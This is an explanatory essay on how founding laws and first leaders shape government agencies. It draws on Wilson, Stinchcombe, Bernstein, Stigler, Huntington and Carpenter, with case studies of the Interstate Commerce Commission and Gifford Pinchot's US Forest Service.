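# How founding statutes and first leaders shape government agencies

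## How a founding can shape an agency

Government agencies do most of the daily work that laws require, such as paying pensions, inspecting factories, licensing medicines and, since 2023, testing advanced AI models. Each began with a law or an order, a first head and a first group of staff. Political scientists and sociologists disagree about how much these beginnings shape an agency later. Some argue that an agency's original powers and first leaders fix habits that persist for decades. Others trace the same habits to the work itself, or to the laws, crises and politicians that came later. The answer affects how much care the designers of a new agency should take over its first statute and appointments.

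How an American agency was created can affect who has the legal power to end it. In January 1973 President Richard Nixon announced that he would seek no more money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress had created to run anti-poverty programmes, and the head of the office told grant recipients to start winding down. But Congress had required the grants to run until June 1975, and a federal court blocked the shutdown. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), the judge held that an agency head could not discontinue a programme when Congress had ordered "that it shall go on". No such statute covers the Administrative Review Board in the US Department of Labor. A Secretary of Labor created the board by order and gave it the final decision on whistleblower appeals. An appeals court agreed that the Secretary had the authority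 to do this, and a later Secretary could presumably use the same authority to undo it.

### The legal routes

A founding statute, or organic act, is the law that creates an agency or first gives it its powers. Congress can use it to set where the agency sits in the executive branch, how it is organized internally, what it may do and how much it may spend. In the codebook for a data set on the structure of US agencies, Selin (2018) relied mainly on statutes because their text records the deal between Congress and the President.

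Administrative creation means setting up an agency by executive order, ministerial decision or departmental memo, without a law of its own. To do this, US department heads rely on a "housekeeping statute", which lets them make rules for running their departments, and on their power to delegate duties to subordinates. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare created an Office of Human Development Services in this way, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, found it lawful. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies*, the President generally cannot create a new office headed by a principal officer, a rank that requires Senate confirmation, and officials cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. An agency created by order therefore depends on a parent department for its powers and budget.

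Under a reorganization plan, a president could regroup existing offices unless Congress disapproved. Presidents submitted more than 100 of these plans between 1932 and 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority*, and Nixon used one to create the Environmental Protection Agency. Opponents had to act to stop a plan, whereas ordinary legislation requires supporters to act. In 1984, after the Supreme Court had ruled in another context that one house could not veto executive action, Congress began requiring its approval for plans to take effect, a change recorded in an editorial note in the U.S. Code. The president's authority to submit plans expired at the end of that year.

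These routes overlap in practice. Congress often gives a power to a department head, who then chooses which office will use it. An office can therefore acquire its most important function long after it opens. An agency that a President assembles from older offices inherits staff with a history of their own. In such cases the founding takes several years, and writers who date it differently can reach different conclusions about its effects.

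### Mandate, mission, culture, reputation and autonomy

An agency's mandate is the set of duties that law or formal instruction gives it, while its mission is the purpose that its staff share and act on. In the early 1970s, for example, the Food Stamp programme was part of the Department of Agriculture's mandate but never became part of its mission. *The Political Science of James Q. Wilson* (Rozansky and Lerner, 2012), drawing on Wilson's book *Bureaucracy*, reports that the department's officials thought of their work as helping farmers, regarded food stamps as a distraction and tried to pass them to another department. davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed *Bureaucracy* on the forum LessWrong, adds that the programme made up two-thirds of the department's budget.

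Agency culture is the set of settled assumptions and habits staff use to decide what their job is and how to do it well. A culture can be strong without a mission, since staff may share firm habits but no particular purpose. Culture can also differ by rank. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), an essay on Wilson's ideas, distinguishes operators, who do the front-line work and pass on accepted ways of doing it, from managers, who shield operators from political turbulence, and executives, who defend the agency's territory and resources. A founder's habits might well survive among the operators after every executive has dropped them.

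An agency's reputation is what its audiences, such as legislators, judges, regulated firms and the public, believe about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. Bureaucratic autonomy, in the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's sense, is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences in ways that politicians and organized interests would not have chosen but do not reverse. Autonomy differs from insulation, which covers the design features that shield an agency from later politicians, such as fixed terms, removal only for cause and independent funding. Commissioners with fixed terms may still do whatever the strongest lobby wants, and an agency head whom the President can dismiss at will may act independently for years.

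### How a founding could last

A founding can plausibly affect what officials do thirty years later in five ways: through the agency's legal powers and limits, its staff, its precedents, its reputation and outside groups.

A founding shapes an agency most directly through law. Congress writes a power or a prohibition into the founding statute, and officials who go beyond it lose in court. Changing the rule then takes a new law, which must pass both houses and normally win the President's signature. Opponents can block it at any of these points, so a provision can remain in force when no majority would write it today. Some provisions may have been awkward from the start because, according to structural choice theory, both an agency's opponents and its supporters write the rules. Appropriations can make the arrangement harder to change, because the executive generally cannot move money that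 Congress gave to one named body for a particular function. But a statute preserves only what it specifies, and many specify little. One official goal that davekasten cites from *Bureaucracy*, to "Promote the long-range security and well-being of the United States", is too vague to guide officials' daily work.

The people who first do an agency's job have more influence where the law leaves that job open. The first head hires staff, often from a single profession or a circle of acquaintances. Those recruits become the managers, who then choose, train and promote the next intake. People who dislike the place leave or never apply. Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a critical review of Wilson's book, argues against him that bureaucrats are "both self-selected and survivors", so observers who find that officials' beliefs make no difference are looking at a sample that the agency has already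 filtered. Besley and Persson's *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance* formally models a related idea. Members of an organization identify with their peer group and tend to conform to its norms, and the leader decides how much discretion to pass down in the light of those identities. The model shows how a culture could reproduce itself, but not how often this happens in real agencies. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, about 12 per cent of the original group remain after twenty years, so the culture lasts only if hiring and training pass it on. A sudden expansion or a round of dismissals can interrupt that process.

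Early decisions can also last regardless of who holds the posts. In an agency's first months, its staff have to settle questions that the statute left open, such as which cases come first, what counts as adequate proof and what an application must contain. They put the answers into forms, manuals and rulings. Later officials can follow these answers with less effort than it would take to defend new ones. Firms make investments on the assumption that the rules will stay, and judges usually expect reasons when an agency reverses itself. Naseer and Heine argue in *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy* that the constraints built into initial policy choices alter the choices bureaucrats make afterwards. Their paper is about the budgetary process, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is in, say, a drug regulator.

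An agency gains defenders among the farmers, firms, professional bodies or local governments that arrange their affairs around its programmes and stand to lose if these change. They lobby legislators, supply the agency with information and sometimes recruits, and oppose appointees who threaten the arrangement. Officials may begin the relationship by bringing outside groups into their decisions to avert opposition, a process called co-optation that was central to the sociologist Philip Selznick's work. The relationship may end as capture, where the regulated industry consistently steers its regulator towards its own interests and against the public's. Newer agencies may have less of this outside support. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) reports Wilson's view that agencies once had something like loyal allies and now face "a fiercely competitive collection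 of critics". If he was right, the groups present at a founding are now less able to keep an agency on its original course.

An agency's first visible acts, such as suing a large company or refusing to approve a product, strongly affect its reputation because its audiences know almost nothing else about it. A reputation for toughness or competence then attracts a certain kind of applicant and makes courts and legislators more willing to defer to the agency. Staff have reason to protect these advantages by continuing to act the same way. *Guardians of Public Value*, a collection of case studies of twelve admired organizations from the BBC to CERN, concludes that leadership, learning and luck play a role in becoming and remaining an institution. But the editors chose organizations that had succeeded, so the collection cannot show how many others had equally gifted first leaders and are now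 forgotten.

### Wilson on founders, Stinchcombe on eras

The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) gave the best-known account of how these things fit together inside government. *Bureaucracy* draws on studies of the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Social Security Administration, the Forest Service, prisons and public schools, among others. It argues that agencies' stated goals are too vague for officials to deduce their tasks from them. Instead, the tasks are defined by the situations operators meet every day, their earlier experience, their professional training and their colleagues' expectations. A culture grows out of these tasks, and where operators and managers both share and endorse it, the agency has a sense of mission. On the usual reading of the book, a founding executive has much more room to shape this culture than later executives, who inherit one already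 established. The founder can choose the first operators and decide which problems they tackle first, and this formative experience influences how later operators understand the job.

Readers of Wilson differ on how much he attributes to leaders. Rozansky and Lerner report that, for Wilson, an organization's structure and the character and behaviour of its leaders mostly dictate its culture. The US Justice Department's abstract of his book instead emphasizes how each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. An extract that circulates under the book's subtitle, *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, adds that legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups control an agency's money, staff and goals, so its managers attend to constraints before tasks. All three readings can be true at once, which is roughly what Reason's reviewer complained about, finding "almost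 as many explanations as facts". This would not have troubled Wilson much, since according to davekasten he doubted that anything worth calling organization theory would ever exist. His claim about founders is best read as saying that a first leader has more opportunity to shape an agency than a later one, but may not use it, and the result may not last.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had made a broader claim in a 1965 chapter for the *Handbook of Organizations*. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*, he argued that organizations take on the characteristics that are typical or appropriate in their social environment when they begin, and that the resources available at that time shape them. Organizations from the same period and region therefore resemble one another more than chance would predict, and the entry reports considerable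 historical evidence for this. *Social Structure & Organizations*, a discussion of the chapter by Talking About Organizations, stresses that the initial forms often persisted despite efforts to change them. Stinchcombe allowed that an old form may survive through tradition and vested interest, or because it still works well. His theory is about eras and gives no special place to individuals. If every agency of the 1970s has the same features, that is evidence for his theory and against the idea that each agency got them from its first head.

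### Rival explanations

An agency's task alone may produce a trait that has lasted for fifty years, even if the founding had no influence. Staff who post cheques to pensioners have more pleasant relations with the public than staff who decide whether claimants are truly disabled, regardless of the statute they work under. The Social Security Administration had to move from the first kind of work to the second. In davekasten's summary of Wilson's account, employees who had cheered longer opening hours for the elderly hated the adversarial work of judging disability claims; they missed deadlines, and morale collapsed. The episode partly supports both the task and the founding explanations, because the new work brought conflict but the staff's distress came from expectations they had formed under the old work.

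Later events may shape an agency more than its founding does. A new statute can add powers or take them away. After a disaster or a scandal, legislators may replace an agency's leaders and double its budget. Judges can strike down what officials have done or order them to perform a duty they have neglected. An event that resets the mission as thoroughly as a founding would is called a refounding. The concept is useful, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone who finds no marks of the original founding can look for those of a later one instead.

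Current politics can also keep an agency's conduct constant. Presidents appoint agency heads and set enforcement priorities, and Congress decides the budget every year. If the same coalition controls the presidency and Congress for a generation, the agency's conduct will stay constant even if its past has no influence. Wilson disagreed with the extreme form of this view. He wrote that agencies "are not billiard balls" moved by outside forces, because officials who are free to choose respond to many incentives at once, though this remark doesn't specify how often they are free to choose.

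### Three tests

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, examined more than four hundred units of US executive departments and found that most survive, although some die. But a unit can keep its name for a century while everything else about it changes, so its survival does not show that its founding still shapes it. Showing that requires tracing a particular trait, such as a habit of litigation or a preference for hiring engineers. Three tests help to show whether such a trait comes from the founding.

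A trait that vanished when the founder retired was a personal style. A trait that lasted through a single handover is weak evidence that the founder shaped the agency, because founders often pick their successors. The evidence is stronger when the trait persists under a head who came from outside and wanted something different.

One test of a founding's influence is whether a trait survived a change in circumstances that should have ended it. A fire service that keeps fighting fires for ninety years needs no historical explanation, but one that kept fighting them in the same way after its own scientists had advised against it would. It is hard to say which changes "should" have ended a trait without deciding this after the fact.

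Comparing agencies that have similar tasks but different foundings comes closest to an experiment. It is also the only one of the three tests that directly addresses whether an agency's tasks, rather than its founding, explain its conduct. Good pairs are rare because governments seldom create two agencies for the same job. Foundings also don't happen at random. The coalition that wrote a strict statute and chose a zealous first head may have stayed in power long enough to keep the agency strict, in which case the coalition explains both the founding and the later conduct.

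The Department of Agriculture and its food stamps show how the tests work together. Congress founded the department in 1862, so by the 1970s its attachment to farmers had outlasted its first leader by about a century. The attachment also survived a large change in circumstances, when food stamps, which served mainly poor households, came to take up most of the budget. Both facts suggest that the attachment came from the founding. But farm organizations and the members of Congress who represented them were still pressing for the same priorities in the 1970s, and their pressure could have kept the department loyal to farmers whatever had happened in 1862. Separating the two explanations would require a second department, with a different origin, that ran a similar programme under similar pressure from the farm lobby.

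## The Interstate Commerce Commission and the theory that regulators age

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate the railroads. By the 1950s political scientists were using it as their main example of a regulator that began by protecting the public and ended by protecting an industry, and had built a general theory on it. But they disagreed about the cause. The railroads may have controlled the commission from the start or won it over as it grew older, or the commissioners may have been carrying out new laws that favoured the railroads.

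### The law of 1887

Farmers and merchants had complained for years about high and unequal railroad freight rates. Several Midwestern states set maximum rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. In Congress, John Reagan of Texas wanted to ban particular practices and leave enforcement to the courts, while Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois wanted a commission that would apply broader standards. *The Misunderstood Thomas Cooley* (Postell, 2020) describes the Interstate Commerce Act as a compromise between the two that gave the commission limited powers and judges a large role.

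The Act required all rates to be "reasonable and just", but Milestone Documents' *Interstate Commerce Act* notes that the Act did not define those words. A rate might be reasonable because it covered the cost of the journey, because it gave investors a fair profit or because customers elsewhere paid the same, and these tests can produce different results. Other provisions were more exact. They banned rebates and other devices for charging one customer more than another for a "like and contemporaneous service", restricted charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line, and outlawed pooling, in which rival railroads shared traffic or revenue to keep prices up.

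The five commissioners could investigate, demand annual reports and rule on complaints. But if a railroad ignored a ruling, they had to ask a court to enforce it. According to Postell, the judges reviewed both the facts and the law with little or no deference to the commission.

### Cooley's court-like commission

The first chairman was Thomas Cooley, who had spent twenty years on the Michigan Supreme Court and written the era's most influential treatise on constitutional law. Both sides could accept him. He had refused to let a town subsidize a railroad, but he also held that railroads, like ferries and inns, had to serve the public on equal terms.

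Under Cooley, the commission worked much like a court. It heard evidence from both sides of a complaint, published a reasoned opinion and treated it as precedent, so the meaning of "reasonable" developed case by case. Postell cites the legal scholar Paul Carrington's view that this procedure, which was stricter than the law required, was Cooley's main contribution. Cooley was also cautious about power. He dismissed newspaper reports that railroad magnates were trembling as "sheer bosh", and told his wife he put more faith in "moral influence" than in "coercive power".

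The procedure may not have been Cooley's own idea. Okayama, who studied the commission's origins, finds that Cullom and his allies had already designed the commission with courts in mind, because critics objected that only judges should decide disputes over private rights. Another chairman would probably have faced the same pressure to act like a judge.

Cooley had more personal influence over the commission's rate decisions. When railroads asked the commission in 1888 to raise rates that competition had driven too low, he refused. Postell thinks the statute could have supported the request, but Cooley read "just and reasonable" as a ceiling that protected the public, not a floor for "reckless carriers". William Morrison, one of the original commissioners, succeeded him and began to challenge railroad rates systematically. A 2015 Cato Institute article attributes this harsher approach simply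 to a change of personnel. The economist Arthur Hadley, in a passage reprinted in the Ann Arbor District Library's *A Tribute To Judge Cooley*, had concluded from the commission's early work that personal power mattered more than technical authority. If Hadley was right, Cooley's successors could not inherit much of what had made the commission effective.

### Defeat in court and two new mandates

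The commission soon lost most of its technical authority as well. In May 1894 Morrison and his colleagues ordered railroads to reduce freight rates to a list of southern cities. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had never given the commission this power. It could declare a past rate unreasonable, but it could not set a reasonable future rate and have a court enforce it. In a second case that year, the Court let railroads justify higher charges for shorter hauls by pointing to competition at the more distant stop. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the commission no longer had authority "to do anything of an effective character". An encyclopedia entry on the two cases, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, counts one successful appeal by the commission to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Histories of the period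 often give a slightly different tally, with the railroads winning fifteen of sixteen cases up to 1905.

Congress restored the commission's power in the Hepburn Act of 1906, after farmers, shippers and President Theodore Roosevelt pressed for it. The commissioners could now set a maximum future rate after holding a hearing and condemning the existing one. Gordon points out in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* that Congress still did not tell them how to decide what was reasonable. But judges became more respectful of the commission. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) dates the peak of its power and prestige to the following decade, when it still relied on public support.

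The Transportation Act of 1920 changed the commission's purpose. Congress told it to set rates that would give the railroad industry as a whole a fair return on its capital, and to plan how to merge the railroads into a limited number of systems. The commission could also take excess profits from strong railroads to help weak ones. The act also reversed early policy by letting railroads pool traffic with the commission's approval and letting the commission set minimum rates, the power Cooley had refused to claim. The act was close to a refounding, because commissioners who followed the law now had to worry about railroads earning too little.

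### Bernstein's four stages

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that regulatory commissions pass through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age, though the stages could vary in length. He drew on several commissions, of which the ICC was the oldest and had the longest record.

During gestation, public anger builds for perhaps twenty years before reformers win a law, usually a vague compromise. The ICC fits this pattern well. vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 bills over nearly two decades before Congress passed one. Congress took the act's central phrase from the common law and left it undefined.

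In Bernstein's account, a young commission is eager but inexperienced. The industry has better lawyers and challenges each of the commission's powers in court, while the reformers assume they have won and turn to other things. The ICC's defeats in the 1890s match the first part of this description. But the commission's supporters returned in 1906 and secured a stronger law, so it was far more powerful in its third decade than in its first.

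In the theory, a mature commission has stopped crusading. It relies on precedent, wants good relations with the firms it regulates and comes to see their prosperity as part of its job. The ICC of the 1920s behaved much like this, though Congress had just told it to look after railroad earnings.

Bernstein wrote that in a commission's old age, procedure becomes an end in itself, work piles up, legislators lose interest and the commission protects established firms against newcomers. Huntington had already documented most of these problems at the ICC. Its budget rose only from $10.5 million to $11.4 million between 1947 and 1950, and its staff fell from about 2,280 to 2,160. The commission began considering complaints about combined rail and barge rates in the mid-1930s and did not decide them until July 1948. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93 per cent of cases between 1936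 and 1940, but in only 74 per cent between 1946 and 1950.

These figures show that the commission declined, but not that age was the cause. The ICC turned 33 in the year Congress rewrote its mandate, so its history alone cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the new law. Separating them requires comparing agencies of different ages. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) used data on federal regulators to test Bernstein's claim that agencies grow rigid, lose general support and fall under industry influence as they age. Later writers usually cite the results as failing to support a steady decline with age.

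Weingast (1978) proposed a model in which an agency's decline can be reversed. Politicians serve a large group of voters, such as rail customers, as long as those voters reward them at elections. When the voters lose interest, producers come to dominate the agency, but it can revive if the issue starts winning votes again. This model fits the ICC's recovery in 1906 better than a one-way life cycle does.

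### Huntington on the commission's allies

Huntington also explained the decline without treating age as its cause. He argued that any agency needs more political support than opposition and has to change allies when the balance of power changes. The ICC had relied on farmers and shippers until the First World War, then successfully turned to the railroads as farm groups weakened and the railroads learned to live with regulation. Huntington thought it should have changed allies again after the Second World War, because trucks, barges and aircraft were taking over more of the country's transport. But it stayed with the railroads and began to suffer from what he called "marasmus", a medical term for wasting away.

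Huntington showed how valuable railroad support could be to the ICC. In 1950 President Harry Truman submitted plans to reorganize several commissions and to give more authority to a chairman appointed by the President. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings. The senators rejected the ICC plan 66 to 13 but let similar plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission stand. Huntington wanted Congress to abolish the ICC as an independent agency and move its work into the Department of Commerce. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, he replied that a critic had objected to this new location but had not defended the commission's existence.

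Huntington also quoted an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US Attorney General. When a railroad president asked about getting rid of the commission, Olney advised him to keep it, predicting that it would take the railroads' view more often as it grew older. He expected it to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and protect the companies from harsher laws. Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since because it sounds like a plan, though it records one lawyer's advice, and the railroads spent much of the next fourteen years fighting the commission in court.

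### Captured from birth?

The economist George Stigler offered a simpler explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little, so the firms have more to offer politicians. In return they may want subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors or restrictions on substitute products. If Stigler was right, a regulator serves the industry from the beginning rather than being captured as it ages.

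The law of 1887 does not fit this theory neatly. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that many railroad managers had wanted federal regulation to end their price wars, but in the law Congress banned pooling, the managers' own method of ending them.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which put interstate trucking under the ICC, is a much better example. The commission had reported in 1932 that there was "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect shippers from truckers' charges. Demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum prices imposed on their competitors. According to Huntington, railroad representatives helped draft the legislation, while farm organizations and most truckers initially opposed it. Many truckers later valued the protection. *The Common Carrier Under Modern Conditions* accepts the economists' view that much of the trucking industry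 supported regulation because it limited competition.

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), under which evidence that an industry likes its regulator is not enough to show capture. They argued that a researcher must first explain what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The researcher must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

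On that standard, the 1935 law is a fairly strong case of capture in legislation, though cut-throat competition during the Depression gave Congress another reason to act. The commission's treatment of ships and barges is a better test of the agency itself, because in 1940 Congress ordered it to regulate all forms of transport fairly. Huntington found that it still favoured the railroads, letting them cut rates where they competed with ships and giving the water carriers little relief. Its bureau for water carriers, which also handled other work, had 21 employees. Between 1939 and the end of 1949, the coastal fleet shrank from 235 vessels to 78. Huntington's evidence of favouritism is stronger than his evidence of how much damage it did, because the war had suspended the coastal service and sent its traffic to the railroads. Some of his evidence also came from the shipping companies' own complaints.

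In the same volume, the historian William Novak criticized the whole tradition for portraying the decline of American regulation as inevitable. He pointed out that reformers had worried about private interests corrupting government long before the 1950s, and that regulation was partly their response to that threat. Bernstein and Stigler both leave out much of that history, including the years after 1906 when the ICC used its new powers against the railroads.

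### The commission deregulates

The commission's last two decades pose the most serious difficulty for both theories. Daniel O'Neal, its chairman from 1977, made it easier for new firms to enter trucking. Darius Gaskins, an economist who took over in 1980, pushed the policy further. The established trucking companies and the Teamsters union, which represented many drivers, fought both chairmen, and a captured commission should have sided with them. Congress passed laws in 1980 that removed many of the controls on trucks and railroads. The railroad law is weaker evidence against capture, because many railroads by then wanted freedom to set their own prices. Reese Taylor, President Ronald Reagan's first chairman, then slowed the trucking reforms, which suggests that the choice of chairman still mattered after more than ninety years.

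Deregulation left the commission with little to do. Congress abolished it at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board.

Changes in the law explain more of the ICC's history than its age or capture at its founding. The commission protected shippers under the early statutes and protected railroad earnings after Congress told it to in 1920. Its discretion still mattered, since it favoured the railroads over the barge lines even after Congress had demanded impartiality. The founding most clearly shaped the commission's procedure. In the late 1940s, staff of the Hoover Commission, which was reviewing the federal government, found that the ICC still worked largely by judicial methods and had become more formal as its caseload grew and more lawyers came to specialise in its cases. Cullom and Cooley had chosen trial-like hearings to make the commission impartial,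 but the hearings probably helped the railroads, which could afford to send lawyers to every case.

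## The US Forest Service under Pinchot and after

The US Forest Service manages 193 million acres of national forests and grasslands. Its first chief, Gifford Pinchot, had far more say over its founding than Thomas Cooley had over the founding of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Pinchot campaigned for the law that gave the agency its land, drafted its instructions and helped found the school that trained many of its officers. If a first leader's influence can last a century, it should be easy to find in the Forest Service.

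### How Pinchot won the forests

In 1891 Congress authorized presidents to set aside forest reserves on public land, but it did not define their purposes until the Organic Act of 1897. The act required each reserve to protect the forest, secure water flows or supply timber. The Secretary of the Interior could make rules for "occupancy and use", and could sell dead, mature or large trees once officials had marked them. Both the broad clause on rules and the narrow clause on timber sales later mattered in court.

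The Department of the Interior ran the forest reserves, but the government's trained foresters worked in the Department of Agriculture, where Pinchot took over the small Division of Forestry in 1898. The Secretary of the Interior had to approve any timber harvest worth more than $100, and according to *Centennial Mini-Histories of the Forest Service* the delays were unpopular. Pinchot wanted the reserves transferred to his own office. In 1902 Joseph Cannon of Illinois, who became Speaker the next year, attacked the plan, and the House of Representatives rejected it by 100 votes to 73.

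Congress reversed itself in the Transfer Act of February 1905. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, credits Pinchot, who publicized his bureau's work heavily and brought women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade into one coalition. Under his influence, the American Forestry Association also sponsored a forest congress in Washington that year. Leaders of the lumber, mining, grazing and irrigation industries attended, according to Forestry Days' *History of forestry 1901-1907*. But Interior's troubles also helped him. A land-fraud scandal in Oregon had implicated officials and members of Congress, and the head of Interior's land office had lost his job. It is hard to tell how many votes were due to Pinchot's reputation rather than Interior's troubles.

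The Transfer Act of 1905 moved about 63 million acres and left the 1897 provisions on their use in force. Pinchot therefore worked mainly under a statute that Congress had written for another department, and he interpreted it broadly. He charged ranchers, loggers and miners fees that, in Carpenter's account, Congress had never contemplated in the 1905 act. When ranchers challenged the grazing permits, the Supreme Court sided with the agency in 1911, relying on the broad clause about occupancy and use. The Interstate Commerce Commission had lost its own case over unstated powers in 1897, but Pinchot's position was somewhat easier to defend because he was managing the government's land, while the commission was setting prices for private companies.

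### From doctrine to routine

On the day of the transfer, Secretary of Agriculture James Wilson sent Pinchot a letter that Pinchot had drafted himself. All the resources of the reserves were "for use", subject only to the restrictions needed to make them last. Officials were to settle local questions on local grounds and resolve conflicts by asking what would bring the greatest good of the greatest number in the long run. The Forest History Society's *Grey Towers* (2020) describes this principle as Pinchot's guide to running the forests.

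The principle was too general to settle how many sheep a ranger should allow in a valley, so rangers used the "Use Book", a pocket-sized manual that Pinchot's office first issued in 1905. It set out who needed a permit, how to apply, what to charge and how to deal with trespassers and fires. With it, rangers who had never met Pinchot could apply the doctrine to individual cases.

Pinchot's family endowed the Yale Forest School in 1900, and his friend Henry Graves was its first dean. From 1910 to 1939, every chief of the Forest Service was either Graves or a graduate of the school. The early rangers were mostly local men with practical skills. They earned as little as $900 a year, according to Forest History Today (2003), and had to supply two horses. Some transferred from the Interior Department along with the land. The Forest History Society's *100 Years Of Federal Forestry* (2017) describes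 one of Interior's first rangers, who joined the new service in 1905 and whose grandson and great-grandson also made careers there.

In 1908 Pinchot moved most routine decisions out of Washington to six district offices in western cities. This put authority closer to the forests, but the men who ran the districts had trained in the same few places and followed the same manual. The agency later renamed the districts "regions" and added more.

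### The limits of 1907 and 1910

Western politicians soon tried to stop Pinchot. In 1907 Senator Charles Fulton of Oregon attached a ban to the Department of Agriculture's budget, forbidding new or larger reserves in six western states unless Congress approved them. President Theodore Roosevelt could not veto the ban without also vetoing the budget. Pinchot's staff spent the last days before the signing mapping new reserves, and Roosevelt proclaimed about 16 million acres of them before the ban took effect. The same law ended the agency's right to spend its own receipts, so Pinchot had to ask Congress for money.

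President William Howard Taft dismissed Pinchot for insubordination in January 1910, after Pinchot publicly backed subordinates who had accused Interior Secretary Richard Ballinger of mishandling coal claims in Alaska. Graves succeeded him and kept his policies, though this is weak evidence of Pinchot's lasting influence because the two men were friends. The national forests also stayed nearly the same size under presidents less enthusiastic about conservation. Yearly figures in *Administration of the Public Forest Lands* add up to a net loss of about 7.9 million acres between 1910 and 1913, roughly 4 per cent of what Roosevelt had left.

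### Carpenter's theory and Kernell's objection

Carpenter built a general theory of bureaucratic autonomy on cases like this one. To gain autonomy, officials must first want something that politicians and organized interests do not already want. They also need the capacity to plan and run programmes well, because a reputation without competence soon collapses. Finally, their reputation must be unique and rest on several networks at once, because an agency that only one party or industry admires remains dependent on it. If women's clubs, ranchers and scientists all believe that nobody else can do the job, a politician who attacks the agency angers all of them.

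In Carpenter's account, middle-level officials such as bureau chiefs build these reputations. They often outlast the cabinet secretaries above them, and they recruit through their own networks, as Pinchot did through Yale. Carpenter found that competitive civil service hiring alone was not enough to give officials distinct aims.

He tested the theory by comparing three departments between the 1860s and the 1920s, using more than fifty thousand pages of documents and data on over seven thousand civil servants. The Department of Agriculture won control of the forests, and its chemistry bureau under Harvey Wiley won a national food and drug law a year later. The Post Office, which had few scientists, won rural mail delivery, savings banks and a parcel service. The Department of the Interior had the most formal power but achieved the least. It had vast lands, pensions for Civil War veterans and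 beneficiaries in every state, but congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organization dictated its pension policy. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate dry land, then imposed outside review within about a decade because it had wasted the money.

The comparison is evidence against any theory that relies on founding statutes alone. All three departments were at least a generation old by 1900, and two of them became autonomous only when new officials arrived. Carpenter also used the Interstate Commerce Commission as a warning about capacity. The commission did not adopt the merger plan required by the 1920 act until 1929, after asking Congress three years in a row to relieve it of the task.

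The political scientist Samuel Kernell thought Carpenter had mistaken delegation for autonomy. In *Rural Free Delivery as a Critical Test of Alternative Models* (2001), Kernell took one of Carpenter's best examples, the delivery of mail to farms, and argued that Congress had stayed in charge throughout. In his view, postal officials had discretion only as agents of legislators who wanted rural delivery. In earlier work, summarized on the history website Bunk, Kernell and Michael McDonald argued that members of Congress gave up a patronage system that had served them well because voters increasingly wanted services and party appointees were bad at providing them.

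Carpenter replied in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that his theory had never required officials to defy Congress. The book locates autonomy "less in fiat than in leverage". Officials build a coalition that makes it politically risky for legislators to refuse, and legislators then vote for what the officials wanted. The dispute is hard to settle because a vote in an agency's favour fits both accounts. Evidence of what legislators wanted beforehand would help, and the history of the forest reserves provides some. Members of the House committee on public lands who had voted with Cannon against the transfer had switched sides by 1905, after Pinchot's campaign. The ban of 1907 supports Kernell, because it shows that Congress could stop Pinchot when enough members cared. But Congress left the grazing fees and most of the land alone, so Carpenter seems right about how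 Pinchot gained his powers and Kernell about how far he could extend them.

### Kaufman's five rangers

Fifty years after Pinchot's dismissal, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of how the agency kept hundreds of scattered officers working to the same policies. He studied five of the roughly 800 rangers at the time, along with their districts, in different parts of the country.

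Kaufman expected the agency to fall apart. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* lists the pressures he described. Rangers worked far from their superiors, and communication was difficult. They had their own preferences, and every day they met neighbours, including loggers, who wanted something from the forest. Any of these pressures could have led a ranger to represent local interests, such as the sawmill's.

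The agency's main defence was the "preformed decision", Kaufman's term in the book's chapter *Procedural Devices Preforming Decisions*. Senior officials anticipated the situations rangers would face and prescribed a course of action for each. The ranger then only had to categorise each case and follow the steps. Budgets and management plans narrowed his choices further.

The Forest Service had other ways to detect rangers who departed from the rules. Each ranger kept an official diary of his working time, sent in regular reports and walked the ground with inspectors. A false diary was hard to keep up because the same work also showed in the accounts and in the forest. Members of the public could appeal to a ranger's superiors. The Service also transferred rangers often, so a successor would soon see what each had done. These transfers also kept rangers from forming close ties with the people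 they regulated.

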